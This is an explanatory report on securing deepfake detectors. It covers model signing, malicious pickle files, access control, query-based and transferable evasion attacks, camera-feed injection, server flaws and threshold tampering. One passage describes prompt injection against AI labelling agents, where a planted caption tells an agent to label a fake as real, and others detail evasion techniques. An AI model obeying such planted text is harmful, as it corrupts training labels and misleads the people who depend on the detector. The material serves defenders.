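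Annotators then sign the labels they assign, and the company builds a Merkle tree that covers each image and its label. Any later edit to the label file changes the root. The root can't be used to detect a label that was deliberately false when the annotator signed it, but if the company finds one, the signature identifies the annotator whose other labels it should check.

Preprocessing changes a file's hash, so the hash of a cropped face can't be matched directly to the photo it came from. Under the NSA guidance, each lasting change like this should be recorded in the database as a new, documented entry. The entry needs the hashes of the photo and the crop, along with the exact versions of the cropping code and its libraries. An auditor can then rerun the code on a sample of photos and check whether it produces the same crops.

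For the pretrained encoder, the company checks the publisher's signature and records the file's hash. This rules out a doctored copy, but it would not have caught the apparent backdoor that Huang and colleagues found in a released OpenCLIP model, because the backdoor was in the genuine file.

The training run is the hardest step to verify. The company can sign a statement that a model came from particular data, code and encoder, but nobody can confirm this from the files alone. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that no efficient cryptographic method ties signed training data to the resulting model. Repeating the training often produces a slightly different model, whose hash won't match. The company could train on a processor with a trusted execution environment, hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Outsiders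 would then have to trust the hardware rather than the company.

The company should sign the finished model file together with the preprocessing settings and the threshold. If it signs only the model's parameters, an intruder can raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 without invalidating the signature.

Developers often compress a model to run it on phones or cheaper servers by storing its parameters less precisely, and the signature on the original does not cover the compressed copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined this gap in 198 popular collections of compressed language models. None recorded enough about how the publisher had made the files for an outsider to reproduce them exactly. In a trial on four collections, the published information alone was not enough to reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format. After the researchers supplied two settings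 that the publishers had left out, they rebuilt seven of the eight target files bit for bit. A detector's developer could avoid this problem by recording every compression setting.

Finally, the server checks the signature before it loads the model. It must refuse to start if the signature is missing, because an attacker who can replace the model can also delete the signature. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, warns that an attacker could also restore an older model whose signature is still valid. This attack would work well against a deepfake detector, since an old version is likely to miss fakes from newer generators. The server therefore has to check the version as well as the signer.

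### Model signing in 2025 and 2026

Developers no longer have to build their own signing tools. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A standard format followed in June. It puts one signature over a list of file hashes, which can cover a model's parameters, settings and datasets (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). A detector's developer could use it to sign the model and its threshold together.

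The chipmaker NVIDIA adopted the system early. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Dataset signing started later, and in April 2025 Google (2025) still described it as a future goal.

A signature only helps if someone checks it, and Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that checking signatures at deployment was still a manual job. The time it takes is not a good reason to skip the check. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140-gigabyte model, hashing the file during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%. Kliukovkin ran these tests on a single machine, and they support Kliukovkin's own proposal. Checking the signature itself would also take some extra time. But a face detector is usually a tiny fraction of that model's size, so even hashing it after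 the download should take seconds.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes three levels of maturity in model signing. The first is signing the model file. At the second, signatures also link the model to the things it depends on, as in the chain above. At the third, software automatically checks these records against an organisation's rules.

### Model files that can run code

Some model files are dangerous to open. Python's pickle format stores a model as instructions for rebuilding it, and an attacker can include instructions that run other programs. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that stole login details or gave an attacker remote control of the computer. On a detector's server, such a program could change the detection threshold or replace the verdicts, and the attacker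 would not need to know anything about deepfake detection. Safetensors, a newer format, avoids this risk by storing only the model's numbers.

In March 2025, 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories (collections of model files) contained pickle files, according to Kellas and colleagues. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but they counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures therefore don't show that use fell by four-fifths in a year. Older models often stay in use, and detector developers may still build on them. Some of the new pickle files came from well-known organisations, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so choosing a reputable publisher does not ensure a safer format.

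Developers who need a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which allows only a short list of operations. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, now does this by default. But Kellas and colleagues found that PyTorch's loader would reject at least one file in 15% of the repositories they sampled, and some libraries turn off the restriction to keep their models working.

Scanners look for suspicious instructions in a model file before anyone opens it. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files (25%). People who see so many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings. Qin and colleagues' own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their test set and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones, but it has not yet been tested against attackers who have studied it.

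*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports previously unknown flaws in frameworks that advertise secure loading, and concludes that no file format can guarantee safety. Safetensors also does not protect against a backdoor learned in training, because the backdoor is in the model's weights.

### Component inventories

A company that learns a public dataset contains poisoned images needs to know quickly which of its detectors used that dataset, directly or through a pretrained encoder. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, and an AI version adds models, datasets and their origins. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published a list of the minimum information an AI bill of materials should contain (G7, 2026). The agencies wrote that a bill of materials is "not sufficient" by itself, as Infosecurity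 Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reported, and recommended connecting it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

The information such an inventory needs is often missing. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to generate inventories for 97,940 models from their Hugging Face pages. The inventories all had the basic required fields but often lacked details specific to AI, such as a model's limitations. The study measured how well publishers document their models, not how many publishers or customers use inventories.

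An inventory's accuracy also depends on the honesty of the person who fills it in. A supplier can leave out a dataset, and a signature on the inventory will not reveal the omission.

### How far the NSA guidance is practical

The NSA and its partner agencies combined most of these measures in guidance they issued in May 2025. They advise organisations to record changes to their data in a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but not alter or remove them. They recommend that whoever revises the data sign the revision, using a method expected to withstand future quantum computers. They also advise organisations to verify data before accepting it, sign it on arrival, and stop the training run and audit the data if the database later fails its check. Finally, they urge organisations to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised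 data.

Its main audience is defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The table gives a rough judgement of how far two kinds of smaller organisation could follow it.

| Measure | Small detector team | Public research dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, append-only ledger | Practical with ordinary version-control software and an outside copy of each root | Practical for fixed releases, harder if people can withdraw their images |
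| Signed revisions | Practical if staff sign batches instead of single files | Practical for the maintainers, not for thousands of contributors |
| Supplier certification | Possible with paid vendors, rarely with free sources | Mostly impossible for media from the web |
| Verification on arrival | Easy for hashes, difficult for hidden poison | The same, often with less money and staff time |
| Hash checks on download | Easy to automate | Easy to offer, but users have to run them |

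The ledger is less work than it sounds, but a small team can easily set it up badly. The guidance is meant to ensure that no single party can secretly alter the data. If one administrator controls the images, the ledger and the signing keys, that person can rewrite all three. The team can prevent this by sending each new root to a customer or publishing it in a public log, which takes very little effort and doesn't expose any images. If someone has the right to ask for a photo to be removed, the team can delete it and keep its hash, so the rest of the tree can still be checked.

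Supplier certification offers less assurance than it appears to, because a vendor can truthfully certify that its data contain no *known* compromised files when nobody has looked for any. A buyer would learn more by asking how the vendor collected the media, who labelled them and what tests it ran. Small teams may struggle to get even these answers from a large company whose encoder they download for free.

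Verification on arrival is the hardest measure to carry out in full because it includes finding malicious material as well as checking hashes. According to the guidance, it is impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering out bad data. The guidance suggests trusting an image and caption from the open web only if they appear together on many sites. This could backfire for deepfakes, since a convincing fake can spread to hundreds of sites with a caption that presents it as real. The guidance also advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. A small detector team could follow that advice for its own training images but would probably still depend on an encoder that someone else trained on the open web.

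## Access control over changing, querying and downloading a detector

Hashes and signatures help an owner notice an unauthorised change to a detector. Access control is meant to prevent such changes by limiting what each person or program can do. The three things to limit are changing the detector (its data, labels, code, model file or threshold), sending it files to score, and holding a copy of it. Someone who can only query or copy a detector can't corrupt it, but they can use it to practise evasion.

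### Who can change the detector

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its work requires. Separation of duties means splitting a task so that no one person controls every step. Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after someone other than its author agrees to it.

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 clips from the web, and 2,000 of them are lip-synced fakes, made by using software to change the speaker's mouth and words in a genuine video. A labelling contractor has taken a bribe to make the detector pass such fakes. In the earlier simplified case, where similar items share one score, the contractor must label more than half of the 2,000 clips "real" to bring their score below a threshold of 0.5.

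A dishonest contractor who labels every clip can easily make the detector accept lip-synced fakes as real by mislabeling them. If the developer divides the clips at random among four contractors, the dishonest one gets only about 500 of the lip-synced fakes. Even if that contractor mislabels all 500, the detector's score for lip-synced fakes settles at 0.75, and it still calls them fake.

| What the contractor tries | Control | Result |
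|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling every lip-synced clip | Least privilege: each contractor gets a random quarter of the clips | Stopped at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.8 |
| Changing other contractors' labels | Least privilege: each account can label only its own clips | Stopped |
| Mislabelling the test clips to match | Separation of duties: another team labels the test set | The test reveals the missed fakes, if the team reports results for each kind of fake |
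| Submitting false labels in a large batch | Two-person approval, with a sample check | Slowed |
| Changing labels after approval | Two-person approval of each revision | Stopped, unless the second person is careless or complicit |

Two-person approval works poorly for large batches because the second person can't check everything. If a single contractor mislabels all 2,000 fakes and an employee checks 50 random clips from the full set, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Checking 200 clips raises the chance to 98%, but the employee still has to recognise a convincing fake. Approval works better for small changes that the second person can examine in full, such as a new threshold.

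An employee with the right to release models could weaken the detector without changing the labels, by replacing the approved model file, restoring an old version or raising the threshold. Requiring two signatures on every release prevents this, but only if the server rejects anything without both and the employee can't disable the check or create the second signer's account.

Even when a second person must approve each release, the employee may have some room for abuse. If five candidate models all meet the release criteria, the employee can choose the one that is worst at catching lip-synced fakes, and the second person will see a model that passed its tests. The developer can prevent this by fixing the selection rule before anyone sees the results. A developer rushing to respond to a new generator may also skip the second approval for an emergency update.

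The NSA guidance advises organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment of acquisition, and to give new data and user feedback the same security as the original training data. If a detector learns from user reports, the people who handle those reports therefore need the same restrictions as the labelling contractor.

### Stolen accounts and automated jobs

Someone who steals an employee's login details can do whatever that employee's account can do, and the owner's records will list those actions under the employee's name. Least privilege limits the damage, since a stolen annotator account exposes only that annotator's labels. Two-person approval forces the thief to take over two accounts, but it offers little protection if one administrator can reset both passwords. If employees also need a physical security key to log in, a stolen password is not enough.

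Automated jobs can have more permissions than any employee. A nightly retraining program might collect new media, write labels, train a model and copy it to the live server. Anyone who can edit its script can do all of this without a second person's approval. It is safer to give the program read-only access to approved data and let it save new models only to a holding area, where two people decide whether to release them.

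AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, pose an extra risk because an outsider may be able to redirect them without stealing a password. Vassilev and colleagues explain that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text planted in a web page or document can hijack an agent that reads it. For example, an agent that labels scraped videos may read their captions and comments, where a stranger could write an instruction to label a fake as real.

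An agent that reads outside material should therefore be able to propose labels but not change approved ones. A second agent is a poor substitute for a second person, especially if both agents run on the same model, because a caption that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

### What an opponent learns from queries

A detector that returns scores gives an attacker more information than one that returns only verdicts. Suppose a fake scores 0.93 and a slightly altered copy scores 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict is "fake" both times, so only an attacker who sees the scores can tell that the alteration helped and build on it.

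Hiding the scores makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that use only a model's verdicts, and say that recent query-based evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure is for classifiers in general, and attacks on deepfake detectors may need more or fewer.

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) calculate in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that an attacker could defeat a 99.9% accurate detector by testing an average of 1,000 variations of the same fake. This assumes that each variation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. Variations of one fake are very similar, so a detector that catches the first will probably catch most of the others, and random changes could take much longer to succeed. An attacker who uses each result to choose the next variation could succeed faster.

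### Query limits, coarse answers and vetted accounts

If an attacker needs 1,000 queries, a limit of 20 a day per account stretches the attack to 50 days. With 50 accounts, the attack takes one day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the owner can stop one person from opening many accounts.

Rate limits also do little to protect an inaccurate detector. BitMind's video detector misses 42% of fakes, so a forger submitting unrelated fakes would need an average of two or three attempts to get one through, well within any limit that ordinary users would accept.

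Coarse answers, such as "low", "medium" or "high" suspicion, reveal less to attackers than exact scores do, but they also give honest users less information. A journalist would want to treat a video that scores 0.52 differently from one that scores 0.98, but couldn't tell them apart if both were labelled "fake". An owner can give exact scores to its own reviewers and coarse answers to everyone else.

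A platform may reveal its detector's verdicts even if it has no public upload page. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that immediately removing or labelling a fake gives its maker the strongest signal that the detector caught it. Delaying the response weakens the signal but leaves the fake online for longer. That would suit one of the attackers they invented as examples, a school bully who wants only a few hours of attention.

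Vetting users makes it harder to open many accounts and lets a detector's owner withdraw access from anyone who misuses it. Suppose a government agency steals a newspaper reporter's password for a restricted detector and uses the detector to test its propaganda. The owner notices a spike in traffic and locks the account. Monitoring traffic works against repeated testing, but a thief who uploads one finished video to see whether it passes would look like any other reporter.

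An attacker can also use queries to build an approximate copy of the detector by training a substitute model on its answers. The attacker then practises on the substitute in private and submits only the final fake to the real detector. Limits on queries and monitoring for suspicious ones make copying harder, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around both.

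Some public services let users both query a detector and influence its training. *Unmasking deepfakes with AI*, from the Quebec research institute Mila, describes OpenFake Arena, where anyone can try to fool a live detector and receive an instant verdict. Mila adds every image that evades the detector to the training data, so the upload page is part of the training pipeline, as in BitMind's competition. If a user submitted a genuine photo as a fake and the detector classed it as real, the photo could enter the training data labelled as fake.

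### Attacks that need no queries

An attacker may not need any access to the target detector, because a fake altered to fool one detector often fools others. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *RAID*. They made small changes to 4,800 real photos and 19,200 AI-generated images, calculated to mislead seven detectors at once, and then tested the altered images on other detectors.

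The table gives the results when each colour value could change by up to 16 steps on a 255-step scale. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score real images as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes.

| Detectors available to the attacker | Detectors tested | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | Seven detectors, one at a time | 0.73 to 0.99 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
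| The six others | The same seven | 0.73 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| All seven | Four simple classifiers built for the study | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| All seven | Five detectors trained by other researchers | 0.70 to 0.93 | 0.15 to 0.67 |

The second row probably overstates how well attacks transfer, and so makes secrecy look less useful than it is. Several of the seven detectors have similar designs, so the attacker usually had a detector similar to the target. When Eddoubi and colleagues used only one detector to make the changes, the results depended heavily on design. Changes made with one CLIP-based detector reduced the AUC of the other CLIP-based detectors to 0.20 or lower, but left two detectors of an older design at 0.93 or higher.

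The last two rows are a better guide to what secrecy can protect. All nine detectors in those rows were affected, but seven still ranked images better than chance. Keeping a detector private therefore helps most if its design differs from those of public detectors. A developer who adds a small classifier to the public CLIP encoder and keeps only the classifier secret may gain much less.

An ordinary forger should also reduce the AUC by less than the researchers did, because they altered the real photos as well as the fakes, and a forger would normally alter only the fakes. The researchers don't claim that changes of this size are invisible, and they didn't design them to survive compression or resizing. In a separate test, standard JPEG compression roughly halved the damage to some of the CLIP-based detectors but made little difference to several others.

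In a small test of commercial detectors, Sightengine's detector flagged 66% of 50 unaltered fakes and none of the altered versions. Hive's detector flagged 60% of the unaltered fakes and 44% of the altered versions. The attacker had no access to either company's model.

A developer can quickly test a new detector on the RAID images. Poor performance is strong evidence that attackers could evade the detector, but one that performs well could still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

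### Whether to publish detectors

Leibowicz and colleagues coined the term "detection dilemma" for the problem that detectors become easier to evade as more people gain access to them. *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) sets out six levels of access. The table adapts this list.

| Level of access | What an attacker who gets it can do | Can the owner withdraw it? |
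|---|---|---|
| Code, training data and working program | Study the method and look for gaps in the training data | No |
| Program that runs on the user's computer | Test fakes in private without limit | Rarely |
| Open online service | Test fakes repeatedly, unless the owner limits queries | Yes |
| Secured service for vetted users | Test fakes until the owner notices | Yes |
| Detection on demand, through an allied group | Learn an occasional verdict | Yes |
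| Developer only | Nothing, without breaking in | Not applicable |

The first argument for publishing a detector is that outsiders can check it. A buyer needs a model's parameters to run the main tests for a hidden backdoor, so people who can only query a detector have to trust its developer. Open detectors also help others build new ones. In January 2025, as it was winding down, TrueMedia.org released its image, video and audio detectors for anyone to use, even commercially (*Open source release*, 2025). According to the Miraflow blog, TrueMedia.org had built them by improving detectors that others had published.

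Publishing detectors also helps people whom large companies overlook. Stray and colleagues argue that journalists and civil society groups, especially in poorer countries, are less likely to have access to the best private tools or contacts who could help. Restricting detectors could leave these groups with none, while a government with skilled engineers might steal or recreate them anyway.

The argument for restricting access is that a forger with a copy of the detector can test fakes privately until one passes, without the owner seeing the failed attempts. The first row of the RAID table shows how badly detectors can perform against an attacker who has the model. The forger doesn't need much skill, because one expert can write a program that evades a public detector and share it with others. The company Dessa accepted this risk when it released a detector for fake audio. Its co-founder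 acknowledged that a determined troll could use it to make better fakes, according to Axios' *Revenge of the deepfake detectives* (2019).

Leibowicz and colleagues propose a compromise in which a few trusted organisations would share the strongest detectors, and civil society groups would vet users for weaker versions with query limits. Those users could send the most harmful items to the organisations with better tools. Human x AI Europe's *The Transparency Ecosystem Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the Partnership on AI, the non-profit where Leibowicz worked, still recommended different levels of access.

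The RAID results suggest that if the weaker detector is a reduced version of the stronger one, an attacker can practise on it and probably evade both. The two should have different designs and, if possible, different pretrained encoders. This plan also gives the weaker tool to people who already have less support, so it is fair only if the organisations with better tools respond quickly when those people ask for help.

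Recent rules favour open access, but mainly to tools that look for marks added by AI generators rather than to deepfake detectors. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) commits signatories to provide such tools for their own generators. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups get free access without volume limits, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

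Under the code, detectors that look for traces of generation in unmarked media are optional because they are not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI generated content*. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) also requires the companies it covers to offer a free public tool for recognising their own generators' output, but lets them limit access in response to demonstrable security risks. Neither measure settles whether developers should publish deepfake detectors.

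### What evidence would settle the dispute

Each side relies on claims that researchers could test. The case for restriction depends on forgers practising on public detectors. Vassilev and colleagues describe the closest evidence, which comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping and blurring, with no sign of the careful optimisation used in RAID. But the sample left out pages that the detector had confidently passed, where the best attacks would be.

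TrueMedia.org's release allows a more direct test. Researchers could run its detectors and similar unpublished ones on fakes that circulated before and after January 2025. Both sets of detectors would probably do worse on the newer fakes because of drift. If the published detectors declined much more, that would suggest forgers had used them for practice.

The case for publishing a detector depends on its being useful to the public. Miyachi and Uys, whose company sells a competing detector, report that on a collection of fakes that circulated in 2024, the best open detectors had an AUC of only 0.56 for images and 0.63 for video, compared with 0.90 and 0.79 for the best commercial ones. The commercial developers may have had better training data, so the gap doesn't show that secrecy works. But if open detectors are this close to guessing, journalists who use them and forgers who practise on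 them both gain little.

Access to a tool may also matter less than training. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, asked professional investigators to evaluate six public tools on authentic, altered and AI-generated images. Some tools caught most fakes but raised many false alarms, and others did the opposite. The investigators did better than any of the tools when they relied on their own judgement. A newsroom without such experts might therefore benefit more from a quick answer from a trained investigator than from a copy of the software.

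Until there is better evidence, it makes sense for a developer to start with restricted access if the detector protects something valuable, such as bank accounts, because copies of a published model can't be taken back. The developer can still publish the model later, and in the meantime can let independent testers examine all of it under an agreement, which provides many of the outside checks that supporters of publishing want.

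## Tampering between the uploaded file and the verdict

Access controls limit who can change a detector's model and settings, but a lot of other software handles each file before and after the model scores it. If an attacker compromises that software, the verdicts can be worthless even if the model is sound and its signature is valid. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) shows nine points where someone could interfere with a biometric system, which recognises people by their faces, voices or other physical traits. These points include the camera feed, the processing software, the score and the final decision, and most have an equivalent in a deepfake detector.

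The table follows a file through the inference pipeline.

| Step | What tampering can do | What the operator sees | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera feed | Replace the live picture with a prepared video | An ordinary video session | Looking for virtual cameras, phone emulators and altered apps |
| Decoding and resizing | Give the model the wrong frames, or blurred ones | Lower scores for fakes, as in drift | Processing a sample of files again on a separate machine |
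| Face or speech extraction | Give the model the wrong region, or nothing | More "no face found" results, or no change | Counting empty results and inspecting saved crops |
| Model server | Change the scores or load another model | Normal-looking scores | Scoring a sample again on a separate machine |
| Threshold | Let more fakes pass | Fewer alerts | Comparing the setting in use with the signed one |
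| Reported result | Replace a correct verdict | A plausible verdict | Checking a signature made before the result left the server |

### Injected camera feeds

In a remote identity check, a bank or other company asks applicants to film their faces and compares the video with an identity document. ETSI's *TS 119 461* (2025), a European specification for such checks, distinguishes two ways to cheat. In a presentation attack, an impostor holds something up to the camera, such as a mask or a screen playing a deepfake. In an injection attack, the impostor bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared video into the software.

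According to Carta, an impostor who injects a video avoids holding a screen up to the camera, which the best identity checks easily recognise. The injected video also loses little or no picture quality. Some attackers use a program that imitates a camera, or emulate a whole phone on a computer. Others leave the real camera running and replace its images before they reach the face-recognition software.

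A deepfake detector still examines the injected video and may recognise a face swap. But the video can also be a genuine recording stolen from the victim. Even a perfect detector would call that recording real, and the impostor would pass. The company therefore has to verify both that the video isn't fake and that it came from a live camera.

Some defences look for signs of the tampering method, such as a virtual camera, an emulated phone or odd details in the session's metadata. Others check the video for signs of editing or replay, or ask the applicant to do something unpredictable. That last defence is getting weaker. ETSI warns that face-swapping software can now respond to instructions in real time.

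All these defences are difficult because the impostor owns the phone or laptop. A camera that signed its own output would help, but experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* think signing in the camera's built-in software is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. An ordinary upload page doesn't have this problem, because users can send any file they like and there is no live feed to protect.

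### Standards for testing injection defences

CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) sets out how laboratories should test defences against injection. Carta, who edited it, explains that testers first look for an attack that gets through and then check whether they can reproduce it. They rate each attack by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it takes. A product can be tested at a basic, substantial or high level.

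CEN, a European standards body, approved the document in October 2024 for provisional use. It is valid for three years at first, and after two years CEN asks its members whether to turn it into a full European Standard. The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, was still a working draft in mid-2026. Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication date, the same year the European document's first three years end.

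Companies that follow ETSI's specification must have an accredited laboratory test their injection defences before the end of 2026, and again at least every two years. The test must be at the substantial or high level, depending on how certain the company needs to be of a person's identity. *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) reported in October that the deadline was approaching for qualified trust service providers, which issue legally recognised digital certificates.

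*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes the same specification the reference standard for the identity checks behind qualified certificates from 19 August 2027. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (2026) already applies the specification's testing clauses to one way of signing up remotely for an EU digital identity wallet.

The CEN test covers only data that an attacker swaps in before the software extracts features from it. It doesn't cover presentation attacks, the strength of any cryptography, altered scores or overridden decisions. A company could therefore pass at the highest level even if someone had secretly raised its detector's threshold.

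It is also hard to tell how common injection attacks are. Carta, whose laboratory sells these tests, cites a figure from the company iProov, a 783% rise in 2024, but does not give the number of attacks it is based on.

### Decoding and resizing

Someone who can edit the code that picks out frames could restrict it to the opening seconds of every video, so the model would never receive a fake that starts later. They could also change the resizing code to blur the fine detail the model needs.

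The operator would notice very little of this tampering. Jobs would finish normally, and reviewers who opened the original file would see nothing wrong with it. Fakes would get lower scores, but that also happens when a new generator becomes popular. A routine update could do similar damage if it changed a software library's default resizing method.

To distinguish drift from a change in the pipeline, the operator can reprocess a sample of recent files on a separate machine, using the approved versions of all the software, and compare the final scores with those the live system reported. If the scores match, the cause is probably drift. If they differ by more than rounding errors, something in the live pipeline has changed. Comparing saved frames would locate the change more precisely, but an attacker who controls the live machine could save false copies, whereas a score already sent to a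 customer is harder to hide.

### When the software finds no face

In 2021, Cao and Gong measured how often random noise stopped their face detector, Dlib, from detecting a face. When that happens, the classifier has nothing to score.

| Noise level (standard deviation) | Frames with no face found, Deepfake Detection Challenge | Frames with no face found, four FaceForensics++ datasets |
|---|---|---|
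| 0.2 | 62% | About 10% |
| 0.4 | Nearly 100% | About 85% |

Cao and Gong suspect that the FaceForensics++ figures are lower because its creators chose videos in which software could easily find the faces. If so, 62% is the better estimate for ordinary uploads. The true failure rates were probably higher still, because any result counted as a success, even if Dlib had picked out the wrong part of the picture.

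The noise may have been easier to see than they suggest. They say people can hardly notice it even at 0.4, but if they measured it on the −1 to 1 scale they used for pixel values in training, 0.4 is a fifth of the full range. Noise that strong would normally make a picture look very grainy. Newer face detectors may also cope better than Dlib did, so operators should repeat the test on the one they use.

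Noise is less of a threat to video, because the software looks for a face in several frames. BitMind's system samples about 16 frames per video. If each had an independent 62% chance of failing, all 16 would fail in about one video in 2,000. Frames from the same video are similar and tend to fail together, so the real rate would be higher.

Operators must decide what to do with a file when the face-detection software finds no face. In an invented example, a platform receives 10,000 photos, of which 100 are fake. The software finds no face in 297 (3%) of the 9,900 genuine photos because the faces are dark, turned away or missing. It also finds no face in 62 of the fakes, to which forgers have added noise.

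| Treatment of "no face found" | Result for the 62 fakes | Result for the 297 genuine photos |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | All get through without a score | All get through |
| Failure | All blocked | All wrongly blocked |
| Human review | Reviewers may catch them | Reviewers have to check them too |

Passing these photos is the worst choice if anyone has a reason to cheat, because a forger then only has to defeat the face finder. Human review is better, but reviewers would have to check 359 photos, of which only about one in six is fake. An attacker could also overwhelm them by uploading thousands of pictures without faces.

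Failing a check because the video is unsuitable works best when the person is present and can try again. ETSI requires identity checks to reject such video and tell the applicant to repeat the process under better conditions. After a set number of retries, the check fails. A newsroom can't ask a stranger for a clearer copy of a viral video, so its detector should report "no verdict" and leave the decision to a journalist.

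When BitMind's software finds no face, it scores the centre of the frame instead. This always gives a result, but that area may show only a wall, so the report should state that the software found no face. Speech detectors need a similar rule for recordings in which the software finds no speech.

A sudden rise in empty results can mean that people are uploading noisier files or that someone has tampered with the face finder. The operator can tell which by running the face finder on a saved set of ordinary photos. If it still finds those faces, the uploads have probably changed.

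### Flaws in model servers

A model server is the program that loads a model, receives requests and returns scores. An attacker who controls it can return any score, and the model file on disk will still match its hash.

In 2025, the security company Wiz found three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's open-source model server, that an attacker could combine to turn a minor information leak into control of the whole server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* lists manipulation of the model's responses among the possible consequences. The attacker could exploit the flaws remotely without logging in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server*. NVIDIA has fixed them.

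NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026), published in May, describes a way around Triton's login check that could allow data tampering. The flaw is rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity because an attacker could exploit it over a network with little effort and no account. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation at the time, and the flaw doesn't affect version r26.03 or later. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) recorded another Triton login bypass, rated 6.5.

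Attackers did exploit a flaw in another model server, SGLang, in November 2026. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that the flaw let an intruder run code on one of the company's servers and reach other systems from there. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users. None of these reports describes an attack on a deepfake detector, but any detector that uses the same server software has the same flaws until its operator updates the software.

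Operators should install security updates quickly and keep the model server off the public internet, so that only their own upload service can reach it. The NSA guidance also recommends securing the interfaces that other software uses to connect to a model, and monitoring for unusual behaviour.

Rescoring a random sample of files on a separate machine can reveal altered scores, but it works much better against sustained tampering than against a single attack. If an attacker changes the scores of 70 files out of 10,000 each day and the operator rescores 100, the sample has about a 50% chance of including an altered score on any one day and a 99% chance over a week. If the attacker changes one score and stops, the chance is 1%. It makes sense to rescore every important file, such as a video that could affect an election.

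### A raised threshold

An attacker who can change the threshold doesn't need to change any scores. In another invented example, a detector receives 10,000 uploads, of which 100 are fake. It catches 95 of the fakes and wrongly flags 198 genuine files. Someone then raises the threshold without changing the model file or its hash. On a similar set of uploads, the detector catches only 30 fakes and wrongly flags 20 genuine files.

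| Measure | Approved threshold | Raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 95 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Genuine files wrongly flagged | 198 of 9,900 | 20 of 9,900 |
| Total flagged | 293 | 50 |
| Share of flagged files that are fake | 32% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.0% | 99.1% |

The detector now misses 70 fakes instead of five, but several common measures have improved. Overall accuracy is higher because genuine files are much more common than fakes. Reviewers also have less work, and a larger share of the files they check are fake. An operator who watched only these figures might think someone had improved the detector.

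The clearest warning is the fall in flagged files from 293 to 50, which is far too large to be chance. It could still have an innocent cause, such as fewer people uploading fakes. If the operator has kept the raw scores, it can apply the approved threshold to them and compare the results with the verdicts the detector reported. Any file that scored above the approved threshold but received a verdict of "real" is evidence of a changed setting.

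A change that affects only one customer is harder to notice. A customer who uploads 100 files a day would normally get about three flags, and on about one day in 20 would get none even without tampering. A fraudster might need only one day, but the operator would need to watch that customer's results for several days to notice a drop.

The operator can avoid this wait by checking the setting directly. A signature that covers the threshold helps only if the server uses the signed value. Many programs let a database entry or a start-up option override the settings file, so the signed file can stay intact while the detector uses a different threshold. The check therefore has to read the threshold from the running program. Limiting who may change settings makes tampering less likely, but the check is still needed in case someone gets around those limits.

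### The reported result

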